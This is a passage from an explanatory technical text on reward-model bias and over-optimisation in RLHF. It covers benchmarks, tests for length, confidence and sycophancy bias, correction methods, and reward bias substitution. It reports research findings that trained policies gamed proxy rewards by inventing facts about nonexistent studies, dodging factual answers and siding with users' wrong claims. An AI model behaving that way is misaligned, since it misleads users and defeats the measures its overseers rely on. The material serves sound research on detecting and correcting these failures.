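Labels can conflict even when none of them reflects prejudice. If 80% of parents prefer a short reply about fever and 20% prefer a detailed one, a reward model fitted to their choices scores the short reply higher by log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. If both replies start with a probability of 50%, the exponential formula from the first section gives the short reply a probability of 80% after training at β = 1, 94% at β = 0.5 and 99.9999% at β = 0.1. The reward model represents the split correctly, but training with a weak KL penalty almost eliminates the reply that the minority prefers.

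A choice between two replies also doesn't record how strongly a person prefers one. The 80% may find a long reply mildly annoying, while the 20% may be unable to act on a short one, but their choices count equally.

Forcing equal agreement doesn't help when groups want opposite things. If the reward model gives the short reply a probability p of winning, it agrees with the majority at rate p and with the minority at rate 1 − p. Equal agreement requires p = 0.5, so the two replies must get equal rewards. Weighting the minority's comparisons four times as heavily has the same effect. The policy then keeps its original even split, so each parent has a 50% chance of getting the style they wanted.

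Serving both groups requires giving different people different replies. In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) sorted comparisons into three clusters by the kind of response people preferred and fitted a separate reward model to each. They tested this on 60 simulated raters, of whom 20 preferred concise answers, 20 detailed ones and 20 technical ones. A single reward model matched 46.9% of choices overall, with a gap of 15.9 points between the best- and worst-served groups. The separate models matched 67.9%, with a gap of 9.6 points.

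This is weak evidence about averaging. Guessing would agree with 50% of choices, so the single model had apparently learned nothing useful. A reward that had learned the most common preferences should do at least as well as guessing. The study calls one group the majority, but all three were the same size, so it didn't test whether a larger group dominates a smaller one. It also didn't train a policy. It does show that separate models can recover preferences that one simple model missed.

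Gopinadh and colleagues mention other proposals that infer each user's preferences from their earlier choices or let users set them when they make a request. A portfolio of models, as in the previous section, is another way to offer a choice. All of these methods need a way to identify a user's preferences, and guesses can be wrong. In the simulation, the clusters matched the true groups only moderately well (0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). Guessing from someone's race or gender would bring back the unequal treatment that other methods try to remove. Asking users is safer, and one question is enough to learn how long they want replies to be.

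Designers also have to decide which parts of the reward may vary between users. Parents can reasonably choose between a short reply and a long one, but a parent who dislikes being told to see a doctor should still hear that a six-week-old with a fever needs one. Designers can keep the criteria for urgent care and medicine the same for everyone and let only the style score depend on the user.

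## Testing a reward model for bias before training

A reward model that treats groups of people alike can still give long or confident answers more reward than they deserve. Before training, designers can check for such biases on a fixed test set of responses gathered in advance. The tests take hours and don't require a training run. They are listed below, quickest first. A reward model that passes them all can still fail in training if the policy writes kinds of responses that the test set doesn't contain.

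### Agreement with people and with benchmarks

The first test is to hold back some of the preference data when fitting the reward model, then count how often the model gives the preferred response a higher reward. Designers should hold back all the comparisons for a given prompt together, because they often share a response. With 1,000 comparisons and 70% agreement, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points.

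No reward model can predict labellers' choices with 100% accuracy, because labellers disagree. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other on 73% of comparisons, so the best possible accuracy is between 73% and 84%. It is 73% if they agreed completely on some comparisons and split evenly on the rest. It is 84% if every comparison was equally hard, since two people who each pick the more popular response 84% of the time agree on 73% of comparisons (0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73).

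The held-back labels come from the same people as the training labels, so this test can't detect label bias.

Public benchmarks are a more independent check. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts, about 70% from real conversations that earlier tests had not used. In five of its six domains, the reward model must reward one correct response more than three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%. The last column below shows the results for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the best reward model tested in 2025.

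| Domain | Prompts | What a good response does | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Makes no false statements | 84.6 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Obeys a rule such as "answer without the letter u" | 66.3 |
| Mathematics | 183 | Reaches the right answer | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | Complies or refuses as appropriate | 96.7 |
| Focus | 495 | Answers the question asked | 98.4 |
| Ties | 102 | Gives any one of several right answers | 81.2 |

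In the ties domain, where a prompt has several right answers, every right answer should score above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the right ones. If a reward model scores "red" much higher than "green" when the prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, a policy trained with it would learn an arbitrary habit.

The official score is the plain average of the six domains, 84.1 for this model. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found that the same model still led the benchmark's leaderboard, but they measured its accuracy at 89.4%, probably by averaging over prompts. Weighting each domain's score by its number of prompts raises the average to 88.7, because more than half the prompts are in the two easiest domains. Designers comparing published scores should check which average each one uses.

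*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether style can outweigh content in a reward model's scores. Each of its 1,327 prompts has a correct and an incorrect response, both written in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as bold text. Comparing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt. RM-Bench labels a comparison easy when the correct response has the more elaborate style, normal when the styles match, and hard when the incorrect response has the more elaborate style. In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. It gave 4.47 to the same sentence with "entanglement" wrongly substituted for "superposition", and 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong sentence.

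Guessing scores 50% on RM-Bench. The best reward model in 2024 averaged 70.1%, with 89.0% on easy comparisons and 46.6% on hard ones. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) tested a newer and much larger model, INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, which scored 92.8% on easy comparisons but only 52.4% on hard ones.

### How well benchmark scores predict the trained model

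A reward model's benchmark score is a good guide to how well it performs in best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N responses and the reward model picks one. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 responses to each prompt in seven tests of mathematics, coding and other skills. The correlation between the models' RewardBench 2 scores and the quality of the chosen responses was 0.87.

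Benchmark scores are a much weaker guide to how well a reward model will work in reinforcement learning. The same researchers used PPO to train a policy against each of 17 reward models. Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 raised the average to close to 60. Several with higher scores hardly helped, because they came from a different base model than the policy or had been trained on different prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend applying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to a base model from the policy's own family, instead of downloading the highest-scoring reward model.

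Other studies also found only a loose link between benchmark scores and results after training, although most are small. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models, those with higher scores on the first RewardBench tended to produce worse results after training. Liu, Yao and colleagues report a correlation of 0.55 between RM-Bench scores and the performance of trained policies, compared with 0.21 for the first RewardBench. They used only four reward models, and the reported p-value of 0.07 is consistent with a calculation on twelve points, presumably four models on three kinds of task. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests rewards for individual users' preferences. Its ranking of reward models had a correlation of 0.37 with their ranking after PPO, compared with 0.14 or less for two rival benchmarks.

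A reward model can rank a pair of responses correctly because of a spurious cue. *R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. The share of correct verdicts was a poor predictor of the quality of trained policies. On one benchmark, a score that also took account of whether the reasoning was sound had a correlation of 0.95 with policy quality. Ordinary reward models output only a number, so designers have to infer the reasons from how the number changes with the input.

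Benchmarks are useful for rejecting reward models that score badly, but small differences between good scores predict little about the policies the models will train.

### Correlations with measurable features

The second test is to measure features of many responses and see whether the reward rises with them. Shinoda and colleagues count characters for length, blank lines for paragraphs, pairs of asterisks for bold text, and exclamation marks. They also measure overlap, the share of a response's tokens that appear in the prompt. Confident wording is harder to count, but a language model can rate it from 1 to 10.

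The correlation should come from responses to the same prompt. A correlation pooled over prompts can be misleading, as in this invented example:

| Prompt | Length of three replies (words) | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| "Is 38°C a fever?" | 50, 100, 150 | 1.2, 1.0, 0.8 |
| "My baby has a fever" | 350, 400, 450 | 3.2, 3.0, 2.8 |

For each prompt, every extra 50 words lowers the reward by 0.2, so the correlation between length and reward within prompts is −1. Over all six replies the correlation is +0.91, because the second prompt has longer replies and higher rewards. The difference in rewards between the prompts may come only from the arbitrary constant in each prompt's rewards. A designer who looked only at the pooled correlation would add a length penalty to a reward model that already penalises length.

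This happened when Fein and colleagues tested a published length correction on five reward models, using 64 responses to each of 512 prompts. The correction cut the average absolute correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04 across all responses pooled together, but raised it from 0.10 to 0.12 within prompts. In three models, the within-prompt correlation changed from positive to negative.

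Even a correlation within prompts doesn't prove bias, since longer answers may be better. It can also hide a bias if better answers tend to be longer but the reward model penalises length. A reward model from the research institute AllenAI had a pooled correlation of +0.37 between reward and length on RewardBench 2, yet it strongly penalised long answers in a controlled test. Measuring how length itself affects the reward requires changing the length deliberately.

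### Matched pairs

A matched pair is two versions of a response that differ in one property. To test for a bias towards confident wording, a designer could take 200 cautious replies to parents' questions, write a confident version of each, and subtract the cautious version's reward from the confident version's. Suppose the average difference is 0.3 and the differences have a standard deviation of 1.5. The standard error is 1.5/√200, or 0.106, and the 95% interval is 0.3 ± 1.96 × 0.106, or about 0.09 to 0.51. The interval excludes zero, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the average difference.

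Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward shift of 0.3 raises the probability of preferring the confident version from 50% to about 57%, with an interval from 52% to 62%. Training with a weak KL penalty (β = 0.1) would amplify this small preference, turning an even split between the two versions into 95% confident replies.

How much a shift in score matters also depends on the reward model's scale. In Fein and colleagues' tests on RewardBench 2, the average gap between preferred and rejected responses was 10.7 for one Skywork model and 2.8 for the AllenAI model. A shift of 0.3 is about 3% of the first gap and 11% of the second.

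Given the standard deviation, confident wording lowered the reward in about 42% of the pairs if the shifts follow a bell curve. The designer should check whether these pairs have something in common, such as a topic, because a bias can change direction between topics, as the dialect bias did. Halving the width of the interval would take 800 pairs, which should come from different prompts because versions of the same reply are not independent tests.

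The hardest part is changing only one property. Removing "probably" from a reply also shortens it and may make it false. A useful control is a second set of edits that change about as many words but keep the tone, like the paraphrases in the edit test for rubrics. If those edits shift the reward by 0.2, most of the 0.3 is unrelated to confidence.

A second kind of matched test shows whether the bias is strong enough to make a wrong answer score higher than a right one. The designer keeps the wrong answer fixed and compares it with two versions of the right answer. The result doesn't depend on the reward scale, so designers can compare it across models.

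### Biases in five reward models

Fein and colleagues applied the second kind of test to five reward models. Three belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 series and share a training method, but their base models are Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 0.6B. The other two are the AllenAI model, also based on Llama 3.1 8B, and an older model based on DeBERTa.

The length test used school mathematics problems. A language model wrote correct and incorrect solutions of similar length, then expanded the correct ones from an average of 171 words to 477. The overconfidence test used multiple-choice questions and put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer. The sycophancy test kept only the questions on which the reward model ranked the correct answer first, then added a message in which the user suggested a wrong one.

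| Reward model | Picks short correct answer over wrong one | Picks long correct answer over wrong one | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged | Sides with the user's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 63% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points | 43% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points | 24% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points | 58% |
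| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points | 31% |

Length bias has changed direction. The DeBERTa model didn't separate right from wrong answers of equal length, but it scored long answers higher. The four newer models, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, penalise long answers so much that they more often score a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Some penalty may be reasonable, because a school problem doesn't need a 477-word answer, but it shouldn't be large enough to rank a wrong answer above a correct one.

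All five models also favoured confident wrong answers over hedged ones. When both versions of an answer to a mathematics question were wrong, the Skywork Llama model scored the hedged one higher only 0.7% of the time. Training a policy on such a reward teaches it to state its guesses as facts.

Sycophancy was weaker in the newer models but still common. The test measures only agreement with a stated answer, not praise or a more lenient judgment of a user's essay. It includes only questions that the reward model had answered correctly, so the errors can't be due to a lack of knowledge.

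The position of the correct answer also affected accuracy on multiple-choice mathematics questions. Across positions A to D, the DeBERTa model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 28 points, compared with 8 to 17 points for the newer models. DeBERTa favoured the last option, while the newer models favoured the first.

### Searching for biases nobody has named

Feature correlations and matched pairs can find only the biases that someone thought to test for. Fein and colleagues mention two ways to look for others. Christian and colleagues (2025) rank single tokens by the reward a model gives them, and Movva and colleagues (2026) learn readable descriptions of what preference data favour.

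A designer can run a simple check by scoring every token in the vocabulary as a complete response to one prompt, then sorting the list and reading both ends. If names of one nationality or words of praise cluster at the top, they are worth a proper test. But reward models learn from whole responses, and a token can affect the score differently within a sentence. When Yang scored words in isolation, the results gave the wrong direction for the dialect bias.

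A designer can ask a language model how the two responses differ in each of several hundred preference pairs, without telling it which response was preferred. Grouping the descriptions gives a list of candidate features, such as "ends with a question" or "mentions a professional". The designer can do this with the labelled pairs to see what a reward model could learn from them, and with pairs ranked by the reward model to see what it has learned.

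A wide search also produces false positives. If 200 features have no effect, about ten will still look significant at the 5% level. Each candidate therefore needs to be tested on new matched pairs, from prompts not used in the search.

Fein and colleagues found that reward models can favour the style of particular language models, a bias that few designers would list. They measured how probable each of 4,800 responses was under one language model compared with a panel of others, then correlated this difference with the reward. A positive correlation means that the reward model favours that language model's style. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but all five reward models favoured text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37.

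A policy trained from such a model could earn extra reward for its style. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the correlations pool responses from 2,400 prompts and so have the weakness described earlier. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct may also assign higher probability to good answers than the rest of the panel does.

### Removing a direction from the reward model

After finding a bias, designers can correct the preference data and fit the reward model again, or change the reward model directly. Fein and colleagues' correction needs no retraining. Just before a reward model outputs its number, it represents the prompt and response as a long list of numbers, h. The method looks for a direction in this space that corresponds to the bias:

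1. Collect h for several hundred long correct answers and for short correct answers to the same questions.
2. Subtract the average for the short answers from the average for the long ones, and scale the result to length 1. Call it p.
3. For every new response, replace h with h − α(p · h)p, where p · h measures how far h extends along p. With α = 1, this removes that component completely.
4. Calculate the reward from the new h.

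Suppose h has only two numbers, p = (0.6, 0.8), and the reward is the first number plus half the second. A short answer with h = (2, 1) gets a reward of 2.5. A longer version with h = (3.8, 3.4) gets 5.5. The two differ only along p, so the correction turns both into (0.8, −0.6), with a reward of 0.5. It would not fully remove a difference in any other direction.

The correction worked well on length. The AllenAI model's accuracy on long correct answers rose from 56.2% to 75.5%, while its accuracy on short ones barely changed. The DeBERTa model lost its preference for long answers, which left it at about the level of guessing. Correcting with a direction for hedging reduced the average accuracy lost to hedged answers from 22.6 points to almost nothing. The corrected models still tended to prefer direct answers on questions they got right and hedged answers on questions they got wrong. Position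 bias fell sharply for DeBERTa but barely changed for the Skywork Llama model.

The right strength, α, varies between reward models. In another test, Fein and colleagues added a low, medium or high confidence label to each answer and checked whether the reward model favoured high confidence more often when it was right. With α = 1, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39 for the 8-billion-parameter Skywork Qwen model but fell from 0.35 to 0.13 for the Skywork Llama model. Halving α to 0.5 avoided that fall.

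The method worked poorly on sycophancy. On one set of questions, the correction reduced the rate at which the 8-billion-parameter Skywork Qwen model accepted a user's wrong answer from 37% to 16%. But when the model had got a question wrong and the user gave the correct answer, the rate at which it accepted that answer also fell, from 57% to 17%. The direction seems to represent agreement in general, and a reward model needs some agreement to learn from users who are right.

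Fein and colleagues also classify model style as resistant, but the evidence for this is weaker. They trained a simple classifier to detect each bias in h, removed the direction it used, and then trained a second classifier. For style, the second classifier did little better than chance in most models, much as it did for length.

The length correction had little effect on overall accuracy. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%, although the AllenAI model lost 1.9 points. In best-of-64 sampling on mathematics problems, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Nearly all of this gain came from the DeBERTa model, and the other four moved by 0.2 points or less. The correction therefore does little harm, but in this test it had almost no benefit for the answers chosen by modern reward models.

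### Fixing the neurons that track a feature

Shinoda and colleagues' method, published in April 2026, estimates what the reward would be if the responses did not differ in length or formatting. It does this by changing neurons deeper inside the network, where a neuron is one of the numbers the network calculates on the way to its output. Using 500 examples from RewardBench, the method finds the neurons whose values rise or fall most consistently with a feature. When the reward model scores a new response, the method sets each of these neurons to its median value over the examples. If a neuron is usually 0.2 for short answers and 0.9 for long ones, with a median of 0.5, it is set to 0.5 for both and no longer makes the reward depend on length.

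They applied the method to length, paragraphs, bold text, exclamation marks and overlap at once, in two reward models. It changed 1.7% of the neurons in GRM, which has 2 billion parameters, and less than 0.1% of those in FsfairX, which is larger. The table compares the results on RM-Bench with those of two methods that adjust the reward for length alone.

| Reward model and correction | Easy | Hard | Overall |
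|---|---|---|---|
| GRM, none | 86.7 | 45.7 | 68.0 |
| GRM, fixed charge per character | 84.0 | 51.3 | 68.9 |
| GRM, estimated length effect removed | 69.5 | 67.0 | 68.9 |
| GRM, neurons set to medians | 86.2 | 47.6 | 68.6 |
| FsfairX, none | 88.4 | 49.8 | 71.3 |
| FsfairX, fixed charge per character | 82.4 | 59.6 | 73.0 |
| FsfairX, estimated length effect removed | 59.6 | 80.1 | 71.3 |
| FsfairX, neurons set to medians | 89.0 | 49.0 | 71.2 |

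A reward model that ignored style would score about the same on easy and hard comparisons. By that standard, the new method leaves most of the bias in place. The length adjustments lower scores on easy comparisons. The new method mostly avoids this, but largely because it changes so little. Removing the estimated length effect from FsfairX reverses the bias.

The method did better when the rewards selected training data. Shinoda and colleagues used each reward model to pick the best and worst of five responses to each of about 60,000 prompts, then trained language models on the pairs with direct preference optimisation. With GRM's choices, Llama 3 8B's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 47.5% to 50.1% after the correction, and its length-adjusted win rate rose from 37.5% to 41.9%. With Gemma 2 9B, the plain win rate fell by 0.6 points and the length-adjusted rate rose by 0.4.

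These experiments also add to the doubts about benchmarks. INF-ORM scored 96.6% on RewardBench and the uncorrected FsfairX scored 86.7%, but training on INF-ORM's choices instead of FsfairX's changed the win rates by between −0.1 and +3.7 points.

### Penalising information about the bias

The method in Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, acts while the reward model is learning. It uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The measure is zero only if the two are independent, so it can detect curved relationships that an ordinary correlation misses. The loss becomes

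loss = Bradley–Terry loss + λ · (estimated information about the bias).

A small second network estimates that information. It takes the difference between the reward model's internal representations of two responses and predicts whether the preferred one is longer. The two networks train in turn. The second learns to predict more accurately, and the reward model learns to rank responses while keeping less information about length in its representations. If the preferred response is longer in half the pairs and shorter in the other half, perfect accuracy corresponds to one bit of information and 50% accuracy to none. If the second network predicts poorly, the penalty can be small even when information about length remains. A large λ can also remove useful signals that correlate with length.

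On RM-Bench, the method modestly reduced the correlation between length and reward, from 0.533 to 0.468. Li, Cheng and colleagues don't separate the correlation within prompts from the correlation between them. The effect on a trained policy was clearer. After PPO with this method, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 66.2 on nine tests, compared with 62.8 before training and 63.3 after training against an established Skywork reward model. Its answers on a separate test averaged 679 tokens, down from 754 before training.

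A small amount of bad data can create a formatting bias. The experimenters added pairs in which the content was the same but the labels favoured bold text or lists. These made up 0.7% and 1.4% of the training data, yet an ordinary reward model scored bold versions higher 89.0% of the time and lists higher 92.5% of the time. The new method reduced both figures to about 52%. Deleting the bad pairs did the same, but gave lower accuracy on RewardBench in this experiment.

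The method also appears to succeed on sycophancy, where Fein and colleagues' correction failed, but the two tests are very different. Li, Cheng and colleagues added the phrase "Yes, you are right." to 40% of the training responses, more often to preferred ones. When the phrase later preceded worse responses, an ordinary reward model ranked 82.6% of pairs correctly and the corrected one 88.6%. A fixed phrase is easier to detect and remove than agreement with a user's opinion, which depends on what the user said and whether it was true.

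Correcting several biases together can weaken each correction. When the experimenters penalised both length and the planted phrase, accuracy in the phrase test was 84.4%, compared with 88.6% when they penalised the phrase alone. The correlation with length was 0.445, compared with 0.424 when they penalised length alone and 0.481 with no correction. The combination was still worthwhile because it gave the highest overall accuracy on RM-Bench, 70.0%.

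Designers should repeat the earlier tests after any correction, including those for biases they weren't trying to change. They should also use test data that differs from the data used for the correction. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* that leading methods against reward hacking perform poorly on responses unlike those the reward model learned from. They improved results by training the reward model to predict scores for several separate qualities as well as overall preferences.

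## Testing and correcting the reward under optimisation

As training increases a proxy reward, true quality usually rises at first, then levels off or falls. Researchers call this over-optimisation, and it can happen even with a reward model that passed every test in the previous section. A correction to the reward can fail in the same way, so designers need to check it on responses selected using the corrected reward or produced by a model trained with it.

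### How quality changes as the reward rises

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the classic measurements, made at OpenAI. Human labels would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They then optimised against each proxy and tracked the reward given by the gold model.

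They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-N sampling it has a formula. Take a response that scores higher than a share u of the model's responses. Best-of-N makes it N · u^(N−1) times as likely as ordinary sampling does, and averaging the logarithm of that ratio over the chosen responses gives

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N.

The formula gives 0.6 for N = 4, 3.2 for N = 64 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) treats it as an upper limit on the true KL. For example, if a model always writes the same response, best-of-N changes nothing and the true KL is zero.

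With d for the square root of the KL, the gold reward followed two curves:

best-of-N: gold reward = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d · (a − b · log d).

The number a sets how fast quality improves at first, and b sets how soon the proxy's errors outweigh that improvement. Both depend on the reward model and the optimisation method. If a = 1 and b = 0.25 for best-of-N, the gold reward peaks at 1.00 when N is about 150, then falls to 0.95 at N = 1,000 and 0.66 at N = 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N curve using data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted their results up to N = 60,000.

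Larger proxies and more labels raised the peak, but proxies fitted to fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than guessing. A larger policy gained less from optimisation and peaked at almost the same KL. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-N for a similar improvement, so a KL limit that is safe for one method is a poor guide to a safe limit for the other.

Direct preference optimisation has the same overoptimisation problem, although it trains no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve used for reinforcement learning also fits the win rates of direct preference optimisation. Correcting for length didn't stop the decline in win rates and may have made it worse.

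A fall isn't inevitable. Wang and colleagues trained small Qwen and Llama policies for 600 steps against proxy reward models, with two larger reward models as the gold standard. They put the rewards on a common scale and calculated

unsupported share = 1 − (gain in gold reward / gain in proxy reward).

If the proxy reward rises by 2 and the gold reward by 1, half the proxy gain is unsupported. By the end of training, the unsupported share was between 41% and 66%, but the gold reward had mostly levelled off instead of falling, which the researchers attribute to the KL penalty. In a single run with a penalty a fifth as strong, the gold reward fell by 0.067 standard deviations after its peak, compared with at most 0.007 in runs with stronger penalties.

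The average stayed level, but some behaviours changed drastically. One proxy rewarded confident detail, and policies trained on it invented facts about nonexistent studies, laws and towns in answer to 97–100% of test questions, up from 83–95%. The other rewarded signs of diligence, so policies learned to explain how to look up an answer instead of giving it. Llama policies trained on that proxy answered 2% of simple factual questions correctly, down from 35%, even though their gold reward was higher than before training. The gold reward did not reflect this fall because it was measured on general prompts, which rarely include such questions.

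Quality still collapses in some recent experiments. Yang and colleagues, whose Rubric Dropout method was discussed earlier, graded a policy trained on medical tasks every 20 steps with its training grader and a stronger one. The stronger grader's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training grader's score climbed to 72%. On science tasks, the stronger grader's score fell by about 22 points from its peak.

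The damage can also start early. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal-reasoning model with GRPO and compared it with the original on 320 examples. Training turned 141 right answers into wrong ones and only 4 wrong answers into right ones, while responses grew by 86 words on average and gained citations and legal jargon. On a smaller test, accuracy had already dropped from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45 of 476. The measured KL at that point was only 0.007, so a low KL does not guarantee that quality has held up.

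### How removing one bias can strengthen another

Suppose a proxy gives 1 point for a long answer and 1 point for a confident one, neither of which is quality in itself. With β = 1, the exponential formula from the first section gives these shares of responses:

| Type of answer | Before training | Trained with both points | Trained without the point for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and hedged | 40% | 36% | 22% |
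| Short and confident | 40% | 36% | 58% |
| Long and confident | 10% | 25% | 15% |
| Short and hedged | 10% | 3% | 5% |
| All long answers | 50% | 61% | 36% |
| All confident answers | 50% | 61% | 73% |

Removing the point for length cuts long answers from 61% to 36%, as intended. It also raises confident answers from 61% to 73%, although the reward for confidence hasn't changed. Most long answers in this model are hedged, so rewarding length had also made hedged answers more common. (The totals come from unrounded shares.)

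Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. It differs from over-optimisation because the harm comes from editing the reward, and it can occur even when optimisation is moderate.

They looked for it in a real training run, using GRPO to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for 600 steps with a Skywork reward model and subtracting λ points for every 100 tokens. They did four runs for each value of λ. Stated confidence is the probability the model gave for its own answers to TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions.

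| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

The strongest penalty shortened answers, but the model also answered fewer factual questions correctly and became slightly more confident. Its confidence also predicted less well which answers were correct. None of this happened in the runs without a penalty, so the penalty caused it. A designer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have judged the correction a success.

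The loss of accuracy is better established than the explanation for it. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 with λ = 0 to 0.43 with λ = 8, mostly because accuracy fell by 0.15, while confidence rose by only 0.04. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the penalty removed hedging, which reward models tend to mark down anyway, but they didn't test whether the reward for confidence drove the change. The penalty may simply have been too strong. It subtracted 8 points per 100 tokens, and the average gap between preferred and rejected responses was 10.7 for one Skywork model in the earlier bias tests. There was also little extra length to correct. Training without a penalty had added only 12 tokens, although a cap of 256 tokens limited the growth. The accuracy figure for λ = 8 is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.29 to 0.52.

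Optimisation pressure can affect behaviours other than confidence. Lamparth and colleagues cite a test of the same kind of penalty on three other models, in which the remaining fault was refusing too often. They also analysed 14,375 replies by eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that endorsed the person's behaviour were 125 characters shorter on average, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. A length penalty could therefore favour sycophancy, although it didn't change significantly in their own training runs.

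### Why a fixed test set can't settle the matter

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by how it changes the trained policy's true quality and the spurious cues that the correction didn't target. The last two columns below show how they construct an example of each outcome.

| Outcome | True quality | Other spurious cues | Correlation of length with another cue | Correlation of length with quality |
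|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Rises | No change | 0 | −0.5 |
| Contaminated success | Rises | Change | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Substitution | Falls or stays the same | Change | 0.5 | Just above 0 |
| Overcorrection | Falls | No change | 0 | 0.5 |
| No effect | Stays the same | No change | 0 | 0 |

In these examples, each response has three numerical features (length, another spurious cue and quality), and the reward is their sum. The correction removes length from the sum, which changes the average of each remaining feature by −ρ/β, where ρ is that feature's correlation with length. If β = 1 and the correlation between quality and length is −0.5, average quality rises by 0.5.

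The correlations are for the starting model. Every row uses the same reward, correction and test set, so any score calculated from them is the same in every row. Lamparth and colleagues use this to prove that no score on a fixed test set can always distinguish between success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the designers know the true quality of every test response.

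The example with long and confident answers works the same way. Removing the point for length lowers the share of confident answers from 83% to 73% if 40% of the starting model's answers are long and confident, 40% are short and hedged, and the other two types make up 10% each. If all four types are equally common, the share stays at 73%. The same correction can make confident answers more common in one model and less common in another.

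The theorem has limits that matter in practice:

- It assumes that training reaches the exact solution of the objective with the KL penalty.
- The test responses must come from somewhere other than the starting model, as they usually do in public benchmarks. If they come from the starting model and β is known, a designer can weight each response by exp(r/β) and estimate what the trained policy would do. The estimate becomes unreliable when training favours responses that the starting model rarely writes.
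- It proves that fixed tests can fail, not that they usually do. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with ten reward models in which benchmark accuracy had a correlation of 0.75 with the results of best-of-N and 0.61 with those of PPO.

A companion theorem shows that measuring quality and all the other cues in the trained policies before and after the correction is enough to identify its outcome. This is true almost by definition, because those measurements define the outcomes. It also assumes a measure of true quality and a complete list of spurious cues, which designers don't have.

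The definition of substitution is also broad. It includes any change in another cue, so a correction that reduced flattery and left quality unchanged would qualify. In the table's example, the other cue falls. Designers should check the direction of each change before deciding that it is harmful.

### Published corrections after optimisation

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 papers on correcting preference-based rewards and found that none reported enough to establish a clean success. In five of the papers, true quality fell in at least one setting. Twelve reported that trained or selected responses improved but didn't track enough other cues, and the remaining thirteen didn't isolate the effect on quality. Many of these corrections may work well, but the papers don't report enough evidence to show it.

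Two of the five failures come from the researchers' own re-test of length corrections. One correction estimates a smooth curve of average reward against length and subtracts it. The other removes a length direction, as described in the previous section. The same five reward models each picked one of 64 answers to each prompt before correction and one after. The table shows the length-adjusted rate at which a judge preferred the answer picked after correction. A rate of 50% means no difference.

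| Reward model | Curve subtracted | Direction removed |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 51.2% | 51.8% |

Subtracting the curve nearly eliminated the pooled correlation between length and reward, but it made the choices worse for two reward models. It also lowered the AllenAI model's accuracy on school mathematics problems by 3.6 points. Removing the direction helped four models but harmed the AllenAI model more than subtracting the curve did. That model already penalised long answers, which may be why both corrections harmed it.

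Most of these differences are small, and the comparison is weakened because Fein and Lamparth helped to develop the method that did better and left the rival method at a default setting. The curve method's developers reported gains of about 7 to 9.5 points in length-adjusted win rate when they used it to train models with direct preference optimisation. The re-test shows that a correction can succeed on its own test statistic and still select worse answers, but it doesn't show which method is better in general.

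### A before-and-after test

Designers can use these findings to test any change to a reward, including a new rubric weight or a different grader. The procedure below follows Lamparth and colleagues' recommendations, with some practical additions.

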